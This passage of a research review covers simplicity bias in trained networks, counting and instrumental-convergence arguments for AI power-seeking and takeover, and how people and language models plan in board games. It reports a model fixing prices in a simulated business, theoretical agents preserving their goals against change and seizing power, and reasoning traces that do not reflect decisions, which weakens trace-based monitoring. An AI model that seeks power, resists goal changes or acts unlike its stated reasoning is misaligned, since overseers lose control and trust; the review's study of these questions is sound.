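Researchers can check part of this dispute by experiment. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues (2020) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common form of gradient descent that measures the error on a small random batch of examples at each step. They trained standard networks on standard datasets until the networks made no errors on the training examples, and estimated how often training arrived at each function. Two networks compute the same function if they give the same output for every input considered, even if their weights differ. They then compared these frequencies with the probability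 of getting each function by choosing weights at random and keeping only networks that made no errors on those examples.

The two sets of probabilities correlated closely. In both, a tiny fraction of the possible functions had most of the probability, and these were simple and also did well on new examples. Mingard and colleagues concluded that, to a first approximation, SGD behaves like random sampling and isn't the main source of the networks' bias toward simple functions. Random sampling already has that bias, because far more settings of the weights compute simple functions than complicated ones. They also found smaller differences that depend on the training method.

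Other work supports this with similar reservations. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an earlier comparison, which found promising agreement between training and random sampling but also possible signs that they sometimes differ. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compare the late stage of training to a fluid spreading through porous rock. In their account, SGD settles into a version of the random-sampling distribution adjusted for the fact that training can't easily reach some good solutions from where it is.

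So Pope's denial looks too strong for networks like these. But "random" here means random over weights, which doesn't make all behaviors equally likely. Suppose a million settings of a small network's weights fit the training data. Of these, 900,000 compute the same simple function, and the other 100,000 each compute a different complicated one. Picking a setting at random gives the simple function 90% of the time, whereas picking at random from the 100,001 functions would almost always give a complicated one.

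The difference matters for *counting arguments*, which conclude that training will probably produce a dangerous AI because there are more ways to be dangerous than to be safe. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Pope objected that similar reasoning predicts networks can't learn at all. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now sees 100 new pictures. Only one of the 2^100 ways to label them is completely correct, and nearly all the others are no better than guessing. Yet trained networks usually label most new pictures correctly.

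A defender of counting arguments can reply that they should count settings of the weights, or programs weighted by simplicity, instead of behaviors. This avoids the absurd prediction about cats and dogs, but it makes the argument much harder to complete, because a long list of ways to be dangerous is now only weak evidence. The defender would have to show that dangerous networks occupy more of the weight space than safe ones that fit the training data equally well.

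### From networks to plans

Even a complete answer about which networks training selects would not directly give a distribution over plans. Before training, a developer's expectations about plans combine two sets of probabilities:

P(plan) = Σ P(network | training) × P(plan | network)

The sum runs over all the networks that training might produce. A simplicity bias in training affects the first factor. Bensinger's weighting by length applies to the plans themselves, and the second factor is the rate at which a given network produces each plan.

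Suppose training produces one of two networks. With probability 70% it produces an imitator, which proposes plan A 99% of the time and plan B 1% of the time. With probability 30% it produces a searcher, which looks for the most reliable plan and always returns B. The overall probability of B is then 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1, or about 31%. Lengthening B by two bits need not change this probability, since the searcher does not select plans by length and the imitator proposes B as often as people choose it.

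The developer in this example will get a network that produces B either 1% of the time or always. The 31% reflects the developer's uncertainty about which, and neither network produces B at that rate. Testing on ordinary tasks might not reveal which network the developer has if the two usually agree on those tasks.

We also learn little about what networks will want from knowing that training prefers simple ones. One commenter accepted most of the research on simplicity but was not reassured by it. Simplicity might connect learned goals to the training signal more directly than human goals are connected to evolution. But a human baby also learns from signals in its brain, and people don't grow up wanting what those signals measure. The commenter, for example, did not consider accurate predictions by their visual cortex a central goal in life.

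### Drawing goals at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines what would follow if an AI's goals were random. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, who always chooses whatever best satisfies her desires. He gives every possible history of the world a number for how much Sia would like it. He assumes that each number has the same expected value, is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it, and is independent of the others.

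Gallow first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, if Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for her to stop to develop advanced technology.

He then proves that for any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. With three or more options, however, some can be more likely than others to be best, and he finds three such biases.

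Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results. The expected value of an action that might lead to many different histories is an average over them, so it is rarely extreme. An action with one certain result is therefore more often the best or the worst option. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can later choose between a and b, but if she changes them, she will end up with a. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible histories. If how much she likes each history is drawn from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favorite, so she keeps her desires two times in three. A peer-reviewed paper, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, disputes the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve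 their goals. It argues that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to it.

Finally, Sia prefers actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose she is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If her liking for each prize is drawn from the same distribution, the first prize is her favorite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. But this bias is not a preference for survival, because it also makes her more likely to play Russian roulette when the safe option ends the game and surviving a round leads to another choice.

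Gallow concludes that these biases provide weak support at best for fears of catastrophe. Removing humanity might make the future more predictable, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people fought back. Having no people around might also leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents give her more decisions to make. And even if extermination were more likely than a particular alternative, such as taking up gardening, it could still be very unlikely.

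The main reply came from a commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, who argued that what matters is whether most of the best plans begin by gaining power, rather than how two complete plans compare. Most of the best plans can begin this way even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. In Gallow's prize example, taking the first prize is as likely to beat taking the fourth as to lose to it, yet nine of the ten plans begin with waiting.

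The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent can edit over a million steps. An ordinary edit changes a number by 0.01, but if the agent first improves its technology, each edit can change a number by 0.1. Moving a number by 5 then takes 51 steps, including the improvement, instead of 500. For most random goals in such a world, the commenter expected the best plan to start by improving technology. Gallow had replied to an earlier version that more plans begin with steps that open up further choices, but that such plans also leave more to chance. He did not know which effect would be larger. The commenter then specified a world without chance, in which the number of available actions stays the same, so neither effect applies.

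This reply weakens Gallow's claim that resource acquisition and technology show no general convergence. It doesn't show that the agent would harm anyone, because the imaginary world contains no people who object to the edits. It also still assumes that goals are random. Another commenter thought this was the real weakness of both sides, since "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure over goals. The commenter thought the only measure that isn't arbitrary is how often the actual training procedure produces each goal, which is Turner's objection applied to goals.

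### From useful power to catastrophe

David Thorstad, also a philosopher, asks in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) how strong a convergence thesis must be to support a prediction of catastrophe. He thinks the prediction requires that many agents be likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In his view, it is not enough that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would seek some power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

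One argument for the stronger claim begins with the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals. Thorstad agrees that developers will get some goals wrong, but even an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned. The argument requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or wants something else enough to outweigh that concern. He thinks the usual examples don't show misalignment this severe. In one, an agent that researchers had rewarded for opening chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Such systems were very simple, and a modern language model can explain why collecting keys would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave moral reasons.

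This part of his case is weaker than the rest, because a model that recognizes a plan as bad when asked about it might still choose that plan while pursuing a reward. The version of Claude that fixed prices in a simulated business could presumably have explained why price-fixing is wrong.

His criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. He concentrates on a theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

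Power(s, γ) = ((1 - γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) - R(s)]

V* is the total reward an agent can collect by acting as well as possible from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the agent's ability to do well later, averaged over those reward functions.

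Suppose a patient agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room with two states and stay in whichever it prefers. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers the room in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that when one action leaves an agent with more options than another, the agent tends to prefer that action under most rearrangements of the rewards.

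Thorstad objects that an agent can avoid shutdown without seeking to disempower people. It could, for example, want to stay on to save the whales. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has eight states and the room has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in eight of every ten arrangements of rewards. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would go there and stay, and the danger would be easy to remove. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do.

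Thorstad's last objection is that we can learn little about any actual agent by rearranging rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. In 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange the values he gives these four outcomes, a crime would rank highest. That doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out as he did, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Turner's essay makes much the same point about results of this kind, including his own. An earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, extends Thorstad's criticism to a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares.

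The main answer to Thorstad's 2026 paper appeared before it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Most people who seek power risk failure and punishment, and even success may bring them only a little more power. An agent that could gain control of nearly everything would weigh this differently, because the gain would help with almost any goal and nobody would remain to punish it. This answers the part of Thorstad's case that depends on the risks of seeking power but not the part about scruples, since someone who cares about other people has a reason not to rule them by force even if nobody could stop it.

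A defender could also argue that catastrophe might require only a few capable power-seeking agents, not a wide range of them. If one system in a thousand would seize power given the chance, and developers built a thousand systems with independently formed goals, the probability that at least one would do so is about 63%. But copies of one model share their goals, so a thousand copies would be much closer to a single draw. The other systems might also stop the one that tried.

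## How far ahead people and language models search

Researchers have studied how people and language models choose among plans in the same small board game, four-in-a-row. Players take turns placing pieces on a grid of 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The rules are simple, but the game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, so a player can search only a tiny part of it.

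### Estimating how far people look ahead

As in most studies of how people search, the evidence here comes mainly from people's choices. To reproduce them, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, developed a program that chooses a move in these steps:

1. It ignores some of the patterns on the board at random, as an inattentive player might.
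2. It gives the position after each possible move a quick score, called a heuristic value. The score counts the player's twos and threes that could still become fours, adds something for pieces near the center, and subtracts the same things for the opponent.
3. It drops every move that scores much worse than the best one.
4. It goes to the end of the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores the moves that could come next, and corrects the values of the earlier moves. If another line now looks better, it continues there.
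5. After each round it stops with a fixed probability. It then plays the move with the highest value.

The program also adds random noise to its scores and occasionally plays a random move. Ten adjustable numbers control how much each pattern counts, how often the program overlooks one, how readily it drops moves and how long it searches. For each person, the researchers chose the values that made that person's moves most probable, then tested the program on moves they had held back. For 40 people who played one another, it predicted 41% of those moves, whereas a random guess among 25 empty squares would be right 4% of the time.

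Versions without the tree search predicted people's moves less well. The program also predicted, to some extent, how long people would think about a move (a correlation of 0.35). In a separate experiment with eye tracking, the squares it searched resembled those that ten players looked at (0.54). Thirty observers who knew the game tried to tell the program's play from people's and were right 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

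Van Opheusden and colleagues define *planning depth* as the length of the line the program rates best when it stops searching. When 30 people played over five sessions, their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, it rose by about one move over 100 games. So people seem to look further ahead as they gain experience.

Deeper planning was only part of their improvement. The players in the five sessions gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns, but the estimates are too uncertain to show which mattered more. In another experiment, people with 20 seconds per move looked further ahead than people with 5 seconds, but they didn't play better. According to the fitted program, they also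 overlooked more patterns, which canceled out the benefit.

The program fits most people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, counting both players' moves, which is more than participants reported or earlier studies found. The researchers caution that noise builds up along a line, so the program's later moves are only a loose plan. They also note that the program stops at random, so it often keeps searching after its choice has settled, whereas people tend to stop. A more sensible stopping rule lowers the estimated depth, but people's moves alone aren't enough to determine which version of that rule is right. Estimated depth increases with experience across a range of versions of the program, so this increase is better established than the number of moves.

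### Playing a game for the first time

Those players had time to get used to the game. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how people reason about games they had never played. The researchers created 121 games related to tic-tac-toe, with different boards and rules. In some, a player could place two pieces at once, and in others, completing a line meant losing.

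Their program, the Intuitive Gamer, looks only one move ahead. It scores each move by how much it advances the player's own line and how much it blocks the opponent's, then picks at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. They compared it with random play and with an Expert Gamer, which resembles van Opheusden's program and searches about five moves deep. When 302 people played some of the games once each, the Intuitive Gamer predicted their moves best overall. The researchers also modeled each player's moves as a mixture of the three programs, and the Intuitive Gamer made up more than half of the mixture for 243 of the players.

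People also seem to imagine games this way before playing. Another 238 participants read the rules and estimated who would win. The Intuitive Gamer, playing about six simulated games against itself, accounted for 81% of the variation in the average estimates, and the Expert Gamer accounted for 65%. The participants disagreed enough that no program could have explained more than about 82%.

In a third experiment, 314 people watched recorded games and judged how likely each possible next move was. These judgments give a distribution over moves, so Collins and colleagues could measure its total variation distance from each program's distribution. The Intuitive Gamer's distribution was closest to people's. The Expert Gamer's was further from people's than random play was, by about 0.06 on average. It often gave nearly all the probability to a few strong moves that beginners find counterintuitive.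 Sometimes it spread the probability widely because its deep search had found that every move lost. A better planner can thus have a less human distribution of plans, even when it has the same goal as people.

The Intuitive Gamer predicted play less well in games where completing a line loses. Towards the end of a game, programs that searched deeper predicted play about as well as it did. All the games belonged to a familiar type. A person facing a completely new kind of problem may not know what a promising position looks like, and would then have no basis for judging moves by looking one move ahead.

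### Reading search trees from what language models write

Many language models now write a long text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. In a board game, the trace often contains sentences such as "if I play here, they must block there". Chen, Li and colleagues used these traces to study planning in four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026). They could read the search tree from the trace, whereas researchers who study people have to guess it from the moves.

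Chen and colleagues held a tournament of 1,404 games among 27 language models, with four games between each pair. They left 13 of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of the analysis because these return only summaries of their reasoning. The other 14 produced 9,696 full traces. GPT-OSS-120B appears twice among the 14 because it played at two levels of reasoning effort.

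GPT-5 then turned each trace into a tree by listing every move that the text explicitly considered. For example, a trace might say that the opponent could answer a move at square (2,4) with (1,3) or (2,2), and then mention (0,3) as an alternative first move. The tree would have two first moves, with two replies under the first and none under the second. A person transcribed 140 traces into trees by hand to check the method. GPT-5 found the same maximum depth in 98.6% of them and exactly the same tree in 75%. The trees that differed usually did so by a single move.

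Across language models, the average maximum search depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves, compared with the 4 to 6 that van Opheusden and colleagues inferred for people. Language models that searched more won more often, apparently because they considered more first moves, which Chen and colleagues call breadth. Once they accounted for breadth, depth no longer predicted the win rate. But with only 14 data points, and with depth and breadth rising together, they could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

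GPT-OSS-120B produced larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium. Chen and colleagues consider this causal evidence that more search improves play, because the network was the same at both settings. But a higher effort setting lengthens the whole trace, including the part where the model works out where the pieces are, and knowing the position more accurately would also help it win.

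### Full-tree, myopic and discount models

A trace can contain a line of play that has no effect on the choice of move. To find out how much of the tree matters, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a move from it. All of them use a heuristic value h(s), a score for position s calculated without looking ahead, like the one in van Opheusden's program. They differ in how they calculate V(s), the value that determines the choice. In the formulas, s′ stands for the positions that follow s in the tree.

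The *full-tree* model works backwards from the ends of the lines. It assumes that the language model will choose the best continuation for itself and the opponent the worst:

V(s) = h(s) if the line ends at s

V(s) = max V(s′) if the language model moves next

V(s) = min V(s′) if the opponent moves next

The *myopic* model scores the position right after each first move and ignores everything deeper:

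V(s) = h(s)

The *discount* model mixes the two, using a number γ between 0 and 1. Where a line continues and the opponent moves next,

V(s) = (1 - γ) × h(s) + γ × min V(s′)

and where the language model moves next, max replaces min. With γ = 0 this is the myopic model, and with γ = 1 it is the full-tree model. In all three, the probability of a first move is proportional to exp(V), so moves with higher values are more likely.

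Suppose a trace covers two first moves. Move A builds a promising line, but one of the two replies to it lets the opponent threaten to win in two places at once. Move B is less impressive but has no such weakness.

| First move | h after the move | h after each reply | Full-tree value | Myopic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | -6 or 3 | -6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 | 2 |

The full-tree model assumes the opponent will find the reply worth -6, so it chooses B, while the myopic model chooses A. If the language model plays A, it has made a move to which the myopic model assigned a probability of 88% and the full-tree model less than 0.1%. The discount model values A at 4 - 10γ and B at 2 - γ, so it favors A when γ is below 2/9, or about 0.22.

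Chen and colleagues fitted the myopic and full-tree models to 13 of the 14 language models, since one had produced too few usable trees. The myopic model predicted the moves of all 13 better than the full-tree model did. On turns where the two disagreed, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero in every case. So language models often wrote down a reply that made a move look bad, then played that move anyway. In contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a model with search fitted people's moves better than one without.

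The language models were "myopic" in that they seemed to leave out how their opponents' threats would develop. They did account for threats on the current board, which the heuristic value includes, and the models that gave those threats more weight won more often.

The first moves mentioned in a trace also helped predict the language model's choice. A fourth model, which scored every legal move without using the tree, predicted choices less well than the myopic model did. The gap was largest for language models that mentioned few first moves. These language models had already made much of the decision by the time they compared options, much as a person choosing dinner is limited to the meals that come to mind.

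The patterns in h come from research on people and might not suit language models well, so Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 more general features. The myopic model still fitted better in every case, but γ was no longer close to zero for all the language models. It was zero for ten of the 13, about 0.2 for two, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A γ of 0.44 would be enough to choose B in the example, so at least one language model may have used the replies it wrote down.

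The full-tree model may also lose because the traces contain few replies, a problem that has little to do with myopia. The 140 traces that a person transcribed contained 800 first moves but only 186 replies, so at least three-quarters of the first moves had no written reply. The full-tree model scores these moves before the opponent has answered. It scores the others after the opponent's best written reply, which usually makes them look worse. If the trace in the example had listed no replies to A, the full-tree model would have valued A at 4 and chosen it. If language models mostly write out replies to the moves they are going to play, the full-tree model would mark down those moves. Van Opheusden's program avoids most of this problem because it scores every legal reply to a move before it drops any.

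### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Chen and colleagues also tested the traces directly, in an experiment that doesn't depend on any formula for combining values. Another AI system, Claude Opus 4.7, first labeled each paragraph of a trace by the first move it belonged to and how far ahead the language model was looking. The researchers then deleted parts of the trace, gave the remaining text back to the language model as if the model had just written it, and asked for a move immediately.

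The researchers always deleted the final decision, so that the language model couldn't repeat it. They then deleted everything about the move it had chosen and restored some of that text in stages. For comparison, they did the same with the longest discussion of a move it had not chosen. The table shows how often each of the three language models changed its move.

| Text deleted, besides the final decision | Chosen move | Move not chosen |
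|---|---|---|
| All discussion of the move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the first move alone restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the opponent's replies also restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. So the trace does affect the move, mostly through its discussion of the chosen move. The paragraphs about the first move were almost enough on their own to restore the original choice, and the opponent's replies added very little.

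The deeper analysis may still have influenced the choice. In a trace, a language model may work through several replies and then conclude that the move "looks strong". That conclusion mentions only the first move, so it would be restored with the first group of paragraphs even if it came from the analysis of the replies. The experiment therefore shows that a language model doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis to repeat its choice. Testing whether the analysis influenced the conclusion would require deleting both and letting the model write a new conclusion. The model couldn't do that in this experiment because its reasoning was already closed and it had room for only a short answer.

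The fitted models can detect some of this influence, since a conclusion that took the replies into account should often favor the full-tree choice. Missing replies make the fitted models less reliable, while the deletions are limited by the conclusions that remain in the text. Since the two methods agree despite having different weaknesses, the deeper text probably matters less to these language models than its length suggests, though perhaps not as little as Chen and colleagues conclude.

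### How different the two kinds of search are

The comparison between the language models' depths of 1.00 to 3.48 and people's depths of 4 to 6 is weaker than it looks because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the figures come from different procedures. The models' search trees were read from text, while people's were inferred from their moves. People's own accounts of their thinking also suggested fewer than 4 to 6 moves. The gap might shrink if researchers asked people to think aloud and converted what they said into trees. Researchers could also fit van Opheusden's program to the language models' moves and compare the estimated depths directly.

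It also matters whether language models are compared with beginners or with experienced players. The models in the tournament kept no memory between games, so in one respect they were always playing for the first time. Collins and colleagues found that people playing a game for the first time look about one move ahead. Chen and colleagues note this resemblance, but they think language models match neither group, because their traces look like an experienced player's deep search while their choices look like a beginner's.

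They also contrast human skill, which they say depends mainly on deeper search, with the skill of language models, which depends on broader search. The human data do not fully support this claim. Van Opheusden's players gained at least as much from overlooking less as from looking further ahead. A language model that considers more first moves is also less likely to miss a good one, so the two kinds of improvement may have more in common than they suggest.

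All this evidence about language models comes from a single game and from systems released in 2024 and 2025. It also concerns how players plan. Chen and colleagues did not compare how often people and language models choose each move in the same positions, although four-in-a-row would suit this comparison. Two players who search differently may still agree on most moves, since obvious threats must be blocked.

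### Why a language model might write lines it doesn't use

Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations, which could all be partly true. A language model may be bad at using a deep line because it has to find values scattered through thousands of words and carry them back to the first move in the right order. It may also have learned to judge positions in another way, such as looking for the most striking threat.

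The model's neglect of deep lines may instead be a sensible adjustment to a weak memory for positions. Suppose it keeps track of the board correctly 90% of the time for each imagined move. After five moves, its picture of the board would be right only about 59% of the time (0.9^5), and a decision based on it could be worse than one based on the next move alone. If this explanation is right, a system with a better memory should rely on deep lines more.

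Their last explanation is that thinking takes people time and effort, while language models may lack this pressure, so nothing removes reasoning that makes no difference. Models would then have learned from human text what careful planning looks like, without the limits that keep a person's planning tied to a choice. This would be a specific example of the difference that Kokotajlo expected. But nobody has yet tested it here, for example by penalizing a language model for every line it writes and checking whether the remaining lines have more influence.

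Chen and colleagues warn that people who monitor AI systems by reading their traces could misunderstand why a system acted if a trace contains reasoning that doesn't affect the decision. They suggest rewarding language models during training for using the deep lines they write.

### Planning that the text doesn't show

When Chen and colleagues deleted all discussion of the chosen move from the trace, the language models still played it in 40% to 68% of cases. The start of the trace, which describes the board and its threats, may have been enough to suggest the move again. The models may also have computed the move internally, without producing any text about it.

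Researchers call such internal preparation for later output *latent planning*. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates two kinds of evidence for it. In *probing*, researchers train a small program to predict something from the network's internal activity, such as a word the network will write several words later. If the program succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not be using it. In *activation patching*, researchers copy internal activity from one run of the network into another and check whether the output changes. If it does, the network was using what they copied.

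The difference matters because a network can contain information about the future by accident. While choosing its next word, it may calculate something that also happens to be useful for a later one. *ParaScopes* (2025) mentions this as the "breadcrumbs" explanation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that reading out a future word is therefore not enough to establish planning, and requires evidence that the representation of that word causes the words that come before it.

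In a 2025 experiment on rhyming couplets, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of the rhyming word that a language model was going to write at the end of a line. When they changed it, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed. For example, if they replaced "light" with "kite", the line might be about the wind instead of a lamp. This resembles planning from ends to means, since the intended ending shapes the words before it.

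Coherent text doesn't always require planning ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that separates planning from improvisation, in which a language model finds each next word as it goes. The test changes the internal features that seem to represent a future word. The model counts as planning only if the words leading up to that word change as well. The paper also reports evidence that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a language model to follow requests, refines latent planning but doesn't create it. That supports the view that language models learn some planning from human text before any training for reward.

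How far ahead these networks look internally also seems to depend on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found this in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, which examined language models on artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text. The networks also kept information about correct continuations they didn't write, so they may represent more alternatives than their output shows.

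*ParaScopes* notes that researchers have also found internal look-ahead in networks that play chess and block-moving puzzles. If language models do something similar in four-in-a-row, the quick judgment in the myopic model of their play could already include a few moves of unwritten search. Chen and colleagues studied only the text, so their results don't rule this out. Researchers could test it with activation patching, by changing the language model's internal representation of the opponent's reply just before the model names its own move.

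## Game-playing networks trained with and without human games

Researchers have measured how often machines choose the same moves as people in chess and Go. The study of language models in four-in-a-row did not measure this. By 2020, people had played over a billion chess games on the website Lichess, which records every move. Engineers have also trained some neural networks to copy human moves and similar ones only to win, so it is easier to see what human data contributes than it is with language models.

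### Predicting the move a person will play

Chess engines normally look for the best move. Stockfish does so with a fast search and a formula for scoring positions. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by self-play. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) presents Maia, a system that uses AlphaZero's kind of network to predict the move a person will play instead of the best move.

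Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in the same 100-point rating band. The bands run from 1100 to 1900, and the average Lichess player is rated about 1500. Each network gives every move a probability, and a prediction counts as a match if the player made the most probable move. The tests used about 500,000 positions per band, excluding the first moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

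Versions of Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of human moves, and the best version of Leela matched at most 46%. The Maia networks matched between 46% and 53%, and each was most accurate for players near the skill level it was trained on. They were also almost always better than Leela at predicting people's serious mistakes.

Weakening a chess engine did not make it play like a weak person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg limited Stockfish to different search depths, as chess websites do to make it easier for beginners to beat. Every version matched strong players' moves more often than weak players' moves, and the deepest search predicted moves best even for most weak players. One version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. So an engine can win as often as people at a given level without choosing the moves they would.

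They also measured how often the programs agreed with one another:

| | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 1900 | 65% | – |
| Strongest Leela | 57% | 63% |
| Deepest Stockfish | 42% | 46% |

Kokotajlo expected a network's plans to differ from human plans much more than any two people's plans differ from each other. Leela was trained without human games, yet it agreed with the model of 1900-rated players almost as often as the model of 1100-rated players did. Stockfish, which at the time scored positions by rules that human experts had written, agreed with it much less often. This is only indirect evidence about Kokotajlo's claim, because each Maia network represents a typical player, not a particular person. Leela and Maia also share a network design, which may make them more alike. Still, the table is evidence against the idea that a planner trained without human data must plan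 very differently from people in every domain.

### Why no program matches every move

Suppose 60% of players in some position choose move A and 40% choose move B. No program can match more than 60% of their moves on average. A program that always plays A reaches this limit, although its total variation distance from the players is 0.4. Playing A and B at the human rates reduces that distance to zero but matches only 52% of moves on average (0.6² + 0.4²).

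The match rate is therefore a poor measure of the distance between two distributions. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticizes most current evaluations for using a measure that can't capture the natural variability of human decisions. The pretraining loss, which penalizes a network for giving the actual move a low probability, is a better measure, and some newer studies report it as well.

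A program that always picks the most common move can also play better than the people it learned from. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that the weakest Maia networks seem to do so at low temperatures, because different players make different mistakes and the most common move is often sound. But the strongest Maia network usually plays worse than the players it imitates, except in very fast games, where people have little time to think ahead.

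### Newer models of human players

In chess, the best move depends on the current position and a few facts about the game so far, such as whether the king has moved. A person's next move depends on more of the game's history, because people carry on with plans they have already begun. Maia's match rate rose by about 3 percentage points when it also received the last six moves by each player. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that including seven earlier positions helped substantially, but including 31 was no better than including seven.

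Their system, Maia-3, has the highest match rate so far. The table compares it with other systems on 884,049 positions from fast Lichess games.

| System | Learned from | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the nearest band | human games | 51.6% |
| Maia-2, one network for all levels | human games | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | text | 53.7% |
| Allie | human games | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | human games | 55.9% |
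| Maia-3 | human games | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 is OpenAI's general language model and was not designed to play chess. Given the record of a game in standard notation, it predicted the next human move more often than the original Maia did. This is a rare direct measurement of what Cannell and Pope argued for, since the model had learned a good part of the distribution of human moves from text. However, its training text may have contained an enormous number of game records, so it could have learned from the moves themselves, whereas most human plans have no such complete record.

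Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a chess network called Allie on 91 million games to predict people's moves, how long they think and when they resign. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on. Doubling the size of the network made little difference to its move predictions, which were limited more by the number of available games.

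Other models imitate one person. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents one such system, Maia4All, and describes Maia-2 as a good base for this because it needs only the position, not the whole game. Maia4All first learns from a set of prototype players, each with about 2,500 games. It then matches a new player to these prototypes, so it needs only around 20 games from that player. *UniMaia* (2026) describes human-like play that users can steer with written instructions.

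Knowing who is playing improves move prediction only modestly. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, added 32 adjustable numbers for each player to a model that already used the player's rating. This reduced the loss by 0.3% for players rated just below 2500 and by 1.4% for those between 1000 and 1250, where more moves seem reasonable to the people choosing them. In earlier work, fine-tuning a whole network on one player's games gave larger gains, raising the match rate by 4 to 5 percentage points, but it required at least 5,000 games per player. Players of similar strength have recognizable styles, but most of what these models can predict is common to all of them.

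### When search makes predictions more human

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia worse at predicting people's moves. Exploring only ten lines of play before each prediction lowered the match rate by 5 to 10 points. Jacob and colleagues found that search improved the same networks' predictions when they controlled how far it could move from the networks' original predictions of human play.

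They used Monte Carlo tree search, the method in AlphaZero. The program tries out many lines of play, and starts each one with the move a that has the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) is the average value the program has found so far for move a, and P(a) is the probability that the human-trained network gives that move. N is the number of tries so far, and n(a) is the number that began with a. When the tries are finished, the program chooses a move with probability proportional to n(a). The larger c is, the more closely the program follows P(a) rather than Q(a).

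Suppose people play move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and the search keeps finding a value of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. After 50 tries, a program with c = 5 will have tried B about 10% of the time, as people do. With c = 1 the share is about 22%, and with c = 0.5 it is nearly half.

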